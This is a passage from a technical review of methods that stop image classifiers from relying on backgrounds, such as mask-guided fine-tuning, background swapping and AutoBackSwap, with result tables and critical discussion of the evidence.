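| ImageNet | ordinary photographs | −0.8 | −0.5 |
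| ImageNet-A | photographs on which standard classifiers fail | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons and sculptures | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The smaller gains on art and sketches are consistent with the method reducing background reliance, since such pictures often have a plain background or none. But none of these test sets changes only the background. ObjectNet, for example, also changes the viewpoint, and a network that uses more of the object may be more accurate when the viewpoint changes.

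Chefer and colleagues conclude that the automatic masks work as well as human ones and often better. The results support the claim that they work as well, but the average differences of at most 0.3 points are too small to show that they work better. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with different sets of 500 classes, a single network's ImageNet-A accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points. ImageNet photographs also suit TokenCut because they usually show one prominent object.

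*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) later reran the method on SI-Score, a synthetic dataset that varies the location, rotation and size of objects. The method scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower with TokenCut masks than with human masks in all nine comparisons. The difference is still small, and TokenCut avoids the need for manual outlines.

Removing one loss at a time gives a better idea of which losses produce the gains. The table shows these results for ViT-B with human masks.

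| Losses used | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| All three | 80.3% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| Without the background loss | 81.5% | 19.1% | 39.7% |
| Without the foreground loss | 80.2% | 24.1% | 41.8% |
| Without the confidence loss | 77.8% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Background loss alone | 66.0% | 18.0% | 32.1% |

The background loss accounts for most of the accuracy gain on ImageNet-A and all of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, ViT-B kept 4.6 points of its 7.1-point gain without the background loss, so much of that gain has another cause. DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size with a different training recipe, kept only 1.6 of 4.5 points. The ablation does not include a run with only the confidence loss, which would show how much of the improvement requires a mask. The background loss works badly alone because the network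 can minimize it by reducing the relevance of the whole image to zero.

The gains were much larger than those from the older gradient penalties. Chefer and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the networks with RRR and GradMask, which raised ImageNet-A accuracy by an average of 1.8 and 1.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the new method. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because they found the older penalties hard to tune and had trouble getting the background losses to converge. RRR and GradMask also used the true labels, and ViT-B's results suggest that this choice alone can lower ImageNet-A accuracy by a few points.

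The improvement extended to classes that were not in the fine-tuning set. For three base-size networks, ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 6.4 points on the classes used for fine-tuning and 6.7 on the others. On ImageNet, average accuracy did not fall for the fine-tuning classes but fell by 1.9 points for the others.

Accuracy also fell for some classes. Photographs labelled "pool table" often have other objects in front of the table, and after fine-tuning the network sometimes predicted one of those objects instead.

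### Attention restricted to salient patches

The saliency-guided transformer, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency*, changes the computation instead of the loss, so it needs a saliency map at test time. A separate network predicts where people would look, and the method shrinks this prediction to the transformer's 14 × 14 grid. It keeps the 49, 64 or 81 highest-scoring of the 196 patches, and self-attention uses only these until the last layer.

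Before the last layer, Ma and colleagues add the original embeddings of all the patches back in to recover useful context and the spatial relations between patches. This also lets the class token collect background information once, though only from embeddings that no earlier layer has processed. A simple colour cue such as green grass could probably still reach the class token.

Viewers don't always look at what an image's label names. In a picture of a scene, for example, they tend to look at the people. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the mask at random during training, with a threshold of 0.5, so that the network also learns from whole images.

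The researchers report much better accuracy than ordinary vision transformers on two collections of natural images and two of medical images. This is weak evidence about background shortcuts. The classes in one of the natural collections, FIGRIM, are whole indoor and outdoor scenes, so the distinction between object and background hardly applies. The researchers counted shortcuts by inspecting Grad-CAM attribution maps for cases such as a "house" prediction where the map highlights the sky. This count assumes that the maps correctly identify what the classifier uses.

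### Concepts instead of outlines

Elisha and colleagues argue that a uniform foreground mask is too crude. Chefer and colleagues' foreground loss rewards relevance on a bird's plain flank as much as on its beak, although the beak may be far more useful for identifying the species. Concept-guided fine-tuning replaces the mask of the whole object with masks of the features that characterise its class.

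A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first suggests visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. GroundedSAM, which outlines whatever a text prompt names, then looks for them in 30 images per class. The method discards concepts found in fewer than 15% of the images, which left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, or fewer than four per class on average. The mask S for an image is the union of the outlined regions.

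The fine-tuning again uses 1,500 images and a confidence loss. With Φᵢ for the relevance of position i, on a scale from 0 to 1, the other two losses are

L_concept = −(1/|S|) Σ_{i in S} ln Φᵢ,

L_non = −(1/|S̄|) Σ_{i not in S} ln(1 − Φᵢ),

where |S| and |S̄| are the numbers of positions inside and outside the mask. The logarithm punishes strong background relevance more steeply than a square does. At a relevance of 0.9, the slope of −ln(1 − Φ) is 10, while the slope of Φ² is 1.8.

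To test the choice of mask separately, Elisha and colleagues kept the losses fixed and compared concept masks with ground-truth object masks.

| Network | Masks | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | no fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| ViT-B | objects | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B | concepts | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |
| DINOv2 | no fine-tuning | 83.2% | 17.5% | 36.8% |
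| DINOv2 | objects | 82.0% | 25.9% | 43.2% |
| DINOv2 | concepts | 83.6% | 27.9% | 43.9% |

Object masks give most of the gain in robustness. For ViT-B, they add 8.0 points on ImageNet-A and 6.6 on ObjectNet, and concepts add another 1.9 and 0.6. Concepts have a clearer advantage on ImageNet itself, where they raise accuracy by about a point, while masks alone lower it by more than a point.

Even these differences are uncertain, because the reported scores are inconsistent. For ViT-B with concept masks, *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* gives ImageNet-A accuracies of 24.1%, 26.1% and 27.8% in different experiments, which vary by more than the difference between the two kinds of mask. It also gives DINOv2's initial ImageNet-A accuracy as 17.5% overall but as 24.1% and 21.4% for the two halves of the classes, which can't all be true of the same network.

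Concept masks may also include parts of the background. Elisha and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a branch can help identify a lorikeet and water can help identify a duck. That may be true on ImageNet, but on a dataset like Waterbirds, a mask that includes the water would train the classifier to use the shortcut the method is meant to remove.

### Prompt tuning for CLIP

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new task by learning a few extra input vectors while the network stays frozen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *FVG-PT* that when CLIP made mistakes, with or without tuning, its Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the background. Their method adds a foreground prior to a model whose prompts are already tuned.

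A segmentation model, SEEM, cuts out the foreground of each training image. The tuned model then classifies both the full image and the cut-out, giving the probability distributions p_full and p_fg. Small additional layers, called adapters, learn to produce a third distribution, p_new, from the full image. Besides the usual classification loss, they have the target

L_dist = r · KL(p_fg ‖ p_new) + (1 − r) · KL(p_full ‖ p_new),

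where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The trust score r lies between 0 and 1. If r is near 1, the adapters learn to answer as though the background were missing. If r is near 0, they mostly copy the model's existing answer. At test time they need only the full image.

A small network predicts r from how much the cut-out reduces the entropy of the prediction, how similar the two distributions are, and how much of the image the mask covers. Its training target is 1 if the cut-out has a lower classification loss than the full image and 0 otherwise. This protects against masks that miss the object, but a correct mask can fail the same test when the model relies on the background.

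For example, suppose the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a photo of a cow on grass and 0.6 for the same cow cut out of the photo. The loss is lower with the grass (0.11) than without it (0.51), so the target for r is 0, and the adapters learn from the prediction for the full photo. If grass appears with cows throughout the training data, the gate may switch off the correction in the images that most need it.

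Li, Wang and colleagues also found that emphasising the foreground can reduce accuracy on classes absent from the tuning data. They suggest that backgrounds contain general knowledge that helps with new classes. For those classes, the method bypasses the adapters and mixes the tuned model's scores with the original CLIP's. They tested it with four prompt-tuning methods on 11 datasets and report improvements on old and new classes. Recognising a new class is a different task from recognising a familiar object on a new background, so these improvements are only indirect evidence of robustness to background changes.

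### Whether a better map means a more robust classifier

Most of these methods assume that a classifier whose attribution map lies on the object will be more reliable when the scene changes. Viviano and colleagues started with this assumption but came to doubt it. They trained ResNet-18 networks with several mask-based methods, then measured accuracy under a distribution shift and how much the attribution maps overlapped with the masks.

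In a synthetic experiment, the networks had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. A small box in a corner of the training images indicated the answer, but the box was in a different corner in the test images. In this experiment, networks with better saliency maps also did better on the test images, as assumed.

The pattern did not hold on chest X-rays. In one task, 90% of the training patients with enlarged hearts came from one medical centre, and in the test set 90% came from another. In the other task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the test set reversed this correlation. The table gives the AUC (the probability that the classifier scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one) and the IoU between the gradient map and the mask.

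| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Training on masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff, Viviano and colleagues' own method, trains the network to produce matching features for the full image and a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. This penalises the effect of the background without using an attribution map. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best AUC, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the masks than those from ordinary training. GradMask's maps overlapped most with the masks, but its AUC was no better than guessing. When the training data contained no misleading link, most of the methods did not help, and some did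 considerable harm. For instance, ActDiff's AUC on pneumonia was 0.60, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask may also respond to similar patterns outside it, which would make a saliency map look wrong without necessarily harming the prediction. The misleading cue can also lie inside the mask. For example, the direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs look, so a network can use only the lung pixels and still rely on the shortcut. Ordinary photographs suit these methods better when the object and the misleading background, such as a cow and grass, occupy different pixels. Viviano and colleagues caution that they tested only small medical datasets with large distribution shifts.

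*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) supports the objection for single images. It removes the ventricle from heart ultrasound inputs to find the cases in which a model depends on it. The overlap between map and ventricle identified those cases with an AUC of 0.515 for one model, which is chance level, and 0.666 for another. Overlap did correctly rank three experimental settings by their average dependence, but it understated the differences between them. Attribution maps may therefore be more useful for comparing settings than for judging individual predictions.

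High relevance on the background isn't necessarily a fault. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, 2025) generated six datasets of traffic signs that differ only in how much the camera angle varies and whether signs appear in their usual surroundings. Each has 82 classes, with 500 training and 600 test images per class. Besides the correlation between signs and scenery, they give two reasons a network might use pixels outside a sign: recognising a triangular sign involves its edge against the background, and the distortion of the border reveals the camera angle.

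They conclude that background importance can reflect complex properties of the data and task, not just how well the network has learned. This is an argument against using a single threshold to separate good classifiers from bad ones. The measure still has some use, because their experiments also quantify when background importance rises with changes in the training data. Ignoring a narrow strip around the object would probably remove some of the ambiguity about edges, but it wouldn't settle whether a correlation with the background will still hold when the classifier is in use.

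*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests attribution methods on images of geometric shapes whose backgrounds have the same distribution for every class. Only the shape can reveal the label, so a correct attribution map should match the object mask.

The objection is weaker against Chefer and colleagues' main result, because they measured accuracy on new test sets as well as evaluating the maps. But it is still unclear whether the better maps caused the accuracy gains. Across their seven networks, the overlap between the relevance map and the true object rose by 3.1 to 17.4 points. The two DeiT networks had the smallest rises in overlap and the smallest gains on ImageNet-A, but the other five showed no clear relation between the two measures. For example, overlap rose by 17.4 points for the largest network and 7.5 for ViT-B, while their ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 7.4 and 8.1 points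 respectively.

Attribution maps can also help find possible shortcuts, though they don't prove that the classifier uses them. Moayeri and colleagues sorted images by how well the map matched the object and found misleading background features this way. Changing a suspected feature can then show whether the classifier depends on it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, build such changes into the attribution itself. They divide an image into regions and score a set of regions S by

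F(S) = q(y | only S visible) + 1 − q(y | S hidden),

where q is the probability of the class y. Suppose the grass alone gives "cow" a probability of 0.7, and hiding the grass lowers the probability to 0.4. The grass then scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. If the cow alone gives 0.6 and hiding it gives 0.5, the cow scores 1.1. The grass ranks first and lies outside the mask, so the training loss pushes its score down. Hiding a region is a more direct test of dependence than a gradient, although, as with masking at test time, the classifier may react to the hiding itself.

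Chen and colleagues also trained control models with the same masks but no attribution loss, for example by pasting the objects onto random backgrounds, because masks add information to training however they are used. They then checked their models with attribution methods not used in training, since a network could learn to produce matching maps under one method without changing what it relies on. Agreement with the masks improved in most of these checks, but the researchers describe this only as agreement between maps and masks, not as proof that the classifier depends on the object.

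## Training on swapped and removed backgrounds

Researchers can change the training images so that the background no longer predicts the label, instead of penalising the classifier for using the background. The classifier can then train with the ordinary loss and needs no mask at test time.

### How a mask becomes training data

Suppose a training set has a photograph of a cow on grass and another of a camel on sand, each with a mask for the animal. Making a new training image takes four steps:

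1. Cut out the cow.
2. Remove the camel from its photograph and fill the hole, so that only sand remains.
3. Paste the cow onto the sand.
4. Keep the label "cow".

If image i has the mask mᵢ, and bⱼ is the filled background of image j, the new image is

x̃ = xᵢ ⊙ mᵢ + bⱼ ⊙ (1 − mᵢ),

and its label is yᵢ. A simpler version, background removal, uses plain grey for bⱼ.

Swapping breaks the correlation as long as the choice of j doesn't depend on yᵢ. The table shows this for 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels. Their original backgrounds match the animal 95% of the time, and each animal then gets a background drawn at random from the whole set.

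| Animal | Background | Original images | After swapping (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 950 | 500 |
| Cow | Sand | 50 | 500 |
| Camel | Sand | 950 | 500 |
| Camel | Grass | 50 | 500 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the original images and 50% of the swapped ones correctly. It would still get 50% of the swapped images right if every cow in the originals had stood on grass and every camel on sand. Reweighting can't help in that case because there are no images of cows on sand to weight more heavily, but swapping creates them.

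Mask errors can undo part of the benefit of swapping backgrounds. If the cow's mask includes a strip of grass around the cow, the grass moves with it into the new image, and the classifier can still use the grass as a shortcut. If the camel's mask misses its legs, they stay in the sand, and an image labelled "cow" contains parts of a camel.

### Swaps in self-supervised training

Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, removed and swapped backgrounds during pretraining without labels. The masks came from their saliency detector, DeepUSPS², and needed no human annotation either. Older, hand-designed algorithms first make rough masks. A network pretrained without labels learns to predict these masks, and its cleaner predictions then serve as targets for the final detector. FOUND's second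 stage uses a similar idea.

Ryali and colleagues tested three pretraining methods, MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, each with a ResNet-50. All three train the network to give matching outputs for two altered copies of one image. In a minority of the copies, usually 10 to 30%, they replaced the background with grey or with the background of another image.

MoCo-v2 also pushes an image's vector away from those of other images, called negatives. Let q and k⁺ be the vectors of the two copies and k⁻ the vector of a negative, all scaled to length 1. The loss is

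−ln [exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ))],

where the sum runs over the negatives and τ is a constant. For this method, Ryali and colleagues added a negative that shows a different object on the same background as q. Suppose this is the only negative and τ is 0.2. A network that encodes only the object has q·k⁺ = 1 and q·k⁻ = 0, so its loss is 0.007. If the two copies have different backgrounds, a network that encodes only the background has the reverse, and its loss is 5.0.

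After pretraining, Ryali and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on ImageNet-9.

| Pretraining | Backgrounds | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | unchanged | 81.8% | 70.7% | 11.1 points |
| MoCo-v2 | removed | 84.0% | 76.3% | 7.7 points |
| MoCo-v2 | swapped, with matching negative | 87.9% | 84.1% | 3.8 points |
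| BYOL | unchanged | 86.2% | 79.6% | 6.6 points |
| BYOL | removed | 88.6% | 83.2% | 5.4 points |
| BYOL | swapped | 90.1% | 85.5% | 4.6 points |
| SwAV | unchanged | 82.2% | 71.3% | 10.9 points |
| SwAV | removed | 86.1% | 77.1% | 9.0 points |
| SwAV | swapped | 86.3% | 77.0% | 9.3 points |

A ResNet-50 trained on labels had a gap of 7.3 points, so MoCo-v2 went from clearly worse than supervised training to clearly better.

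Part of the rise in accuracy may come from training on pasted images like those in the test sets. Ryali and colleagues made their replacement backgrounds by tiling, as Xiao and colleagues had done for the ImageNet-9 test images. But this similarity would not explain why the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand shrank, since it should help about equally on both. Grey backgrounds, which look nothing like the test images, also raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 3.6 to 5.8 points.

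Longer pretraining was no substitute. Without changed backgrounds, it lowered MoCo-v2's gap from 11.1 to 10.0 points but raised BYOL's from 6.6 to 9.1.

Ryali and colleagues also changed the backgrounds in only some of the images that MoCo-v2 compares, and measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The baseline was 67.7%. Using grey backgrounds only for the query copy, q, gave 67.8%, so removing the background had almost no effect by itself. Removal helped when the negatives could be grey too, because the model could then no longer use a grey background to tell images apart. Swapping backgrounds gave 68.3% when done only for q and 69.1% when done for both copies. Adding a negative with a matching background raised this to 69.7%.

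The same training lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.5 points on Places-205, a test of scene recognition, where the background is the subject.

### How good the masks have to be for pretraining

Ryali and colleagues tested how much mask quality matters by damaging the masks before using them. The table shows how many points MoCo-v2 still gained on ImageNet over pretraining with unchanged backgrounds.

| Masks | Backgrounds removed | Swapped, with matching negative |
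|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Mirrored half of the time | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Rotated by up to 25° | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Shifted by up to 25% of the object's size | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Replaced by bounding boxes | +0.1 | +1.0 |

Even badly placed masks did no harm on average, but much of the benefit was lost. The undamaged masks in this test came from U²-Net, a detector trained on 10,553 hand-drawn masks. Replacing it with the label-free DeepUSPS² lowered scores by at most 0.2 points in shorter training runs and caused no consistent drop in longer ones. Results on robustness tests were also similar. Label-free masks therefore appear to be about as useful for pretraining as masks from a supervised detector. One likely reason is that a bad mask affects only an occasional copy of an image, and the network already has to cope with random crops that cut off most of the object.

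Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022) used a similar detector in *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets*. They trained it on 2,500 random ImageNet images, again starting from masks made by hand-designed algorithms. Their pretraining method, RELICv2, occasionally removes the background from its large crops. Its loss combines a contrastive term, as in MoCo-v2, with a term that penalizes changes in an image's similarities to the other images when its crop or background changes.

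RELICv2 reached 77.1% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ahead of the 76.5% of a standard supervised network. Masking contributed only a little to this. Tomasev and colleagues found that adding it to a version with two large crops raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.3%, while adding two small crops to a version with four large ones raised it by 1.3 points. On ObjectNet, RELICv2 scored 25.9% and its predecessor 23.8%, but the two differ in their crops as well as masking. Tomasev and colleagues note that their masks are worst when object and background have similar colours.

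### Does supervised training benefit?

Ryali and colleagues applied the same changes to supervised training and found no benefit. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.4% on ImageNet. With removed or swapped backgrounds it scored between 75.9% and 76.6%, depending on how often they changed the background, and training for more than three times as long didn't help. The changes also didn't help RotNet, a self-supervised method in which the network predicts how far an image has been rotated. They suspect that changing backgrounds helps most when the training task compares images, because a shared background then makes it easy to recognise two copies of the same picture.

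But accuracy on ordinary photographs can stay the same even when a classifier becomes much less dependent on backgrounds.

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021), tested supervised classifiers on changed backgrounds and did find gains. They add two kinds of altered image to the training set. A factual image keeps the object, changes the background and keeps the label y. A counterfactual image keeps the background, removes the object and has the label "not y". With q_y(x) for the probability that the network gives to class y, the loss for one training image is

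L = −ln q_y(x) − ln q_y(x_factual) − ln(1 − q_y(x_counterfactual)).

The last term is 2.30 if the network still gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 after the cow is removed from the image, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.1. Chang and colleagues also tried training the network to give all classes equal probability on counterfactual images, but this worked poorly.

The fills for the removed regions included grey, noise, shuffled pixels, tiles of the surrounding scene and the output of a generative network called CAGAN. The table shows results on ImageNet-9 for classifiers trained on about 45,000 images.

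| Images added to the originals | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.0% | 51.5% | 19.5 points |
| factual, background pixels shuffled | 73.8% | 57.1% | 16.7 points |
| counterfactual, filled by CAGAN | 68.7% | 53.3% | 15.4 points |
| both of these | 71.5% | 58.2% | 13.3 points |
| counterfactual, filled with tiles | 58.8% | 46.5% | 12.3 points |

The last row has the smallest gap but the lowest accuracy on both test sets, so choosing by the gap alone would have meant picking the worst classifier. Chang and colleagues left out factual images with swapped backgrounds here because the test images are made the same way, which would have made the comparison unfair.

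On Waterbirds, average accuracy on birds in front of the wrong kind of scene was 76.1% with ordinary training, 80.7% with factual images with noise backgrounds, 85.6% with counterfactual images filled by CAGAN, and 89.6% with both. Using both lowered accuracy on birds in front of the usual scene from 98.4% to 94.8%. With only two classes, "not landbird" means "waterbird", so the counterfactual loss trains the network to call an empty forest a waterbird. This does more than make the background uninformative, and it may explain the drop in accuracy on usual scenes.

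The gains were much smaller on real photographs. Chang and colleagues trained on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images from some locations and tested on images from others. The AUC on new locations was 70.2 with ordinary training and between 68.9 and 71.9 with any one kind of added image. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.9 to 2.8, so none of these differences is clear. The best combination, counterfactual images with a penalty on background gradients, reached 74.0, and the penalty alone reached 72.2. The filling network had never trained on such scenes, which may have limited the gains. New locations also differ in lighting, which swapping backgrounds doesn't address.

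Chang and colleagues also tested whether classifiers were more accurate when their attribution maps lay more on the object. Across all their models, how much the maps lay on the object explained 8% of the variation in accuracy on Waterbirds images with mismatched backgrounds and 16% on images from new camera locations. Viviano and colleagues had reported a similarly weak link.

### AutoBackSwap

Roder and Schweighofer designed AutoBackSwap, published in June 2026, for datasets in which no image breaks the pairing of object and background. It works in five steps.

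1. A person labels a few hundred training images on a coarse grid of 16 × 16 patches, marking every patch that contains part of the named object. For Waterbirds this meant 287 images and a little over four hours of work.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these grids to predict the foreground and then processes the whole training set.
3. The method turns each prediction into two masks. A strict one cuts out the object with as little background as possible. A generous one removes the object from its scene, so that no part of it stays behind.
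4. A generative network, AOT-GAN, fills the holes in the scenes.
5. During training, the method rotates, resizes and shifts each object and pastes it onto a random scene. The classifier trains only on these composites.

The method chooses a scene by picking a class at random and then a background from that class, which requires no background labels. If such labels are available, it can pick a background type at random instead of a class, but on Waterbirds this changed worst-group accuracy by less than a point.

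The table compares worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, with and without the two rare groups in the training set.

| Method | Extra information | All four groups | Rare groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary training, stronger image alterations | none | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | images balanced by group | 90.7% | 15.1% |
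| Chang and colleagues | ground-truth masks for every image | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | coarse masks for 287 images | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Without the rare groups, AutoBackSwap lost less than a point and beat Chang and colleagues' method by 13.1 points. The stronger alterations in the second row mix images and change their colours, so generically adding variety doesn't solve the problem.

AutoBackSwap did better with 287 coarse masks than Chang and colleagues' method did with thousands of exact ones. A plausible reason is that Chang and colleagues' loss still includes the original images, in which the background always matches the class once the rare groups are removed. AutoBackSwap never trains the classifier on those original pairings of object and background. Roder and Schweighofer didn't test this explanation separately, and the methods also differ in how they alter the objects. With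 a vision transformer, AutoBackSwap's lead grew to 44.3 points (89.8% against 45.5%), but they had not retuned any method for that architecture.

These results are not evidence for label-free saliency maps, because a person who knew which object the label names taught the detector which one to keep. FOUND and TokenCut lack this guidance and can keep the wrong object. Roder and Schweighofer did not test a DINO-based map in place of the detector.

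Waterbirds also suits the method unusually well. Its images are themselves composites, so swapping backgrounds recreates the missing groups almost exactly, whereas a real duck in a forest might also differ from one on water in posture and lighting. The training images contained none of the rare groups, but Roder and Schweighofer had chosen the settings for all methods on the full version of Waterbirds, partly by worst-group accuracy on its validation images.

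### Spawrious and vehicles

Spawrious, the collection of generated dog pictures, offers two kinds of test. In the one-to-one versions, 90% of each breed's training pictures show a landscape unique to that breed, and the other 10% show a landscape that all four breeds share. The test pictures swap the breeds' unique landscapes. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share one pair of landscapes and the other two share another pair. The test pictures swap the pairs, and no training picture shows the new combinations. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

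| Version | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |

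Group DRO helped in all the one-to-one versions, where the shared landscape partly breaks the correlation, and in none of the many-to-many versions. Both mask-based methods helped in nearly all of them. AutoBackSwap's lead over Chang and colleagues' method mostly disappeared, and several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

SAM 3 generated the masks here from the prompt "dog". Chang and colleagues' method used them at full resolution for every image, while AutoBackSwap's detector was trained on only 400 of them, reduced to the coarse grid. Roder and Schweighofer restricted the detector's training masks in this way to imitate hand labelling, and they point out that anyone who already has masks for the whole dataset doesn't need a detector.

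They also generated a dataset, Spurious Vehicles, with four types of vehicle in four settings, arranged like the many-to-many versions. Ordinary training scored 9.5% in the worst group and AutoBackSwap scored 87.2%. Replacing the detector's masks with exact ones raised AutoBackSwap's score to 90.1%. This suggests that coarse masks lower the score by a few points, but the size of the loss is uncertain because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of about 2 points.

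### Mask resolution and filling

On Waterbirds without the rare groups, grids of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 patches substantially lowered worst-group accuracy, regardless of how many images had labels. Grids finer than 16 × 16 gave modest gains, but only with enough labelled images, because finer masks are harder to predict.

The direction of the error in the patch labels mattered more than its size. Roder and Schweighofer compared labels that mark a patch as foreground if a single pixel belongs to the bird with labels that require the bird to fill the whole patch. The generous labels reduced performance only slightly, while the strict ones reduced it sharply. Strict labels exclude the edges of the bird from the foreground and presumably leave them in the background, where they end up in images of the other class.

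*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* offers some support for the second explanation. Its method pastes birds onto scenes from a separate collection, so the backgrounds can't contain remains of other birds. Masks that cut off the bird's edges lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 1 point, while rectangular boxes, which include much more background, lowered it by about 9.

How AutoBackSwap filled the holes made little difference. Filling with AOT-GAN scored about 2 points higher in the worst group than filling with shuffled patches, shuffled pixels or the image's average colour. A fixed grey and random noise did worst. The filling mattered more in Chang and colleagues' counterfactual images, where CAGAN raised accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds images but shuffled pixels lowered it from 76.1% to 71.7%. The labels probably explain the difference. In counterfactual images, a visible patch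 of filling always goes with the label "not y", so the network can learn to detect the filling and ignore the scene. In AutoBackSwap, the filling appears equally often with every label.

### Hiding what the classifier already uses

MaskTune, a method from 2022, trains an ordinary classifier, computes an attribution map for each training image and covers the highest-scoring regions. It then briefly fine-tunes the classifier on the covered images with their original labels, which forces it to use other parts of the image. The method needs neither foreground masks nor images that break the usual pairing of object and background.

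If the classifier recognised cows by the grass, MaskTune hides the grass, and the classifier has to learn what a cow looks like. But if it already recognised them by their shape, MaskTune hides the cow and trains the classifier to use the grass. Chang and colleagues' method would label that same image, grass without a cow, "not cow". It can do so because a foreground mask adds outside information about which region should count, while MaskTune relies only on an attribution map of the region the classifier uses now. MaskTune therefore suits cases where there is good reason to think the classifier learned the shortcut first, and it depends on the attribution map being right.

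### Background-invariant CLIP features

The composites in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, published in May 2026, serve to retrain the image network of CLIP or of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. The method relies on a regularity in these models. Their vector for a scene is close to the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the background,

z ≈ v_fg + v_bg.

On 300,000 composites, the cosine similarity between the scene's vector and this sum averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.66 for a DINOv2 model of similar size.

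In the first stage, a frozen copy of the network processes the same bird on K random backgrounds, and the method averages the resulting vectors:

a ≈ v_fg + (1/K) Σₖ v_bg,ₖ.

As K grows, the second term approaches the average background, which is the same for every bird and so says nothing about the class. The variance of what remains falls as 1/K, so with 100 backgrounds its standard deviation is a tenth of that for a single background. In the second stage, the network learns to map every composite of the bird to the vector a, using the loss

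1 − cos(f(x̃), a).

The network then stays frozen while a linear classifier learns the Waterbirds task from its features. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the Waterbirds training images. The middle row is a control trained on the same composites with the same amount of compute, but with class labels as targets.

| Training on composites | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
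|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| class labels as targets | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| averaged vectors as targets | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Under perfect correlation, CLIP gained 67 points, 47 from the composites alone and 20 from the averaged vectors. Only the data for the linear classifier was perfectly correlated, since the network had already been trained on composites of birds on all kinds of backgrounds. The composites also came from the same two collections as Waterbirds, one of birds and one of scenes, so the network was well prepared for this particular test.

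Another control used two arbitrary vectors as targets, one for each class. The network still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on synthetic images, but only 11.7% on real images. With these targets, it learned to ignore the backgrounds in composites but lost most of what CLIP had learned about real birds.

With the averaged vectors, some of the robustness did carry over to real photographs. On two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the original networks. Species and background were again perfectly correlated in the classifier's training data. In another test, the classifier learned from cars on grass and trucks on water. Retraining on composites of other vehicles improved worst-group accuracy by 30 points, although the composites contained no trucks.

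The method needs a mask for each object it pastes, but it can work with few objects. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with 50 cut-out birds, each shown on at least 16 backgrounds, was within 3 points of the accuracy with about 5,000 birds.

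## What a foreground mask cannot fix

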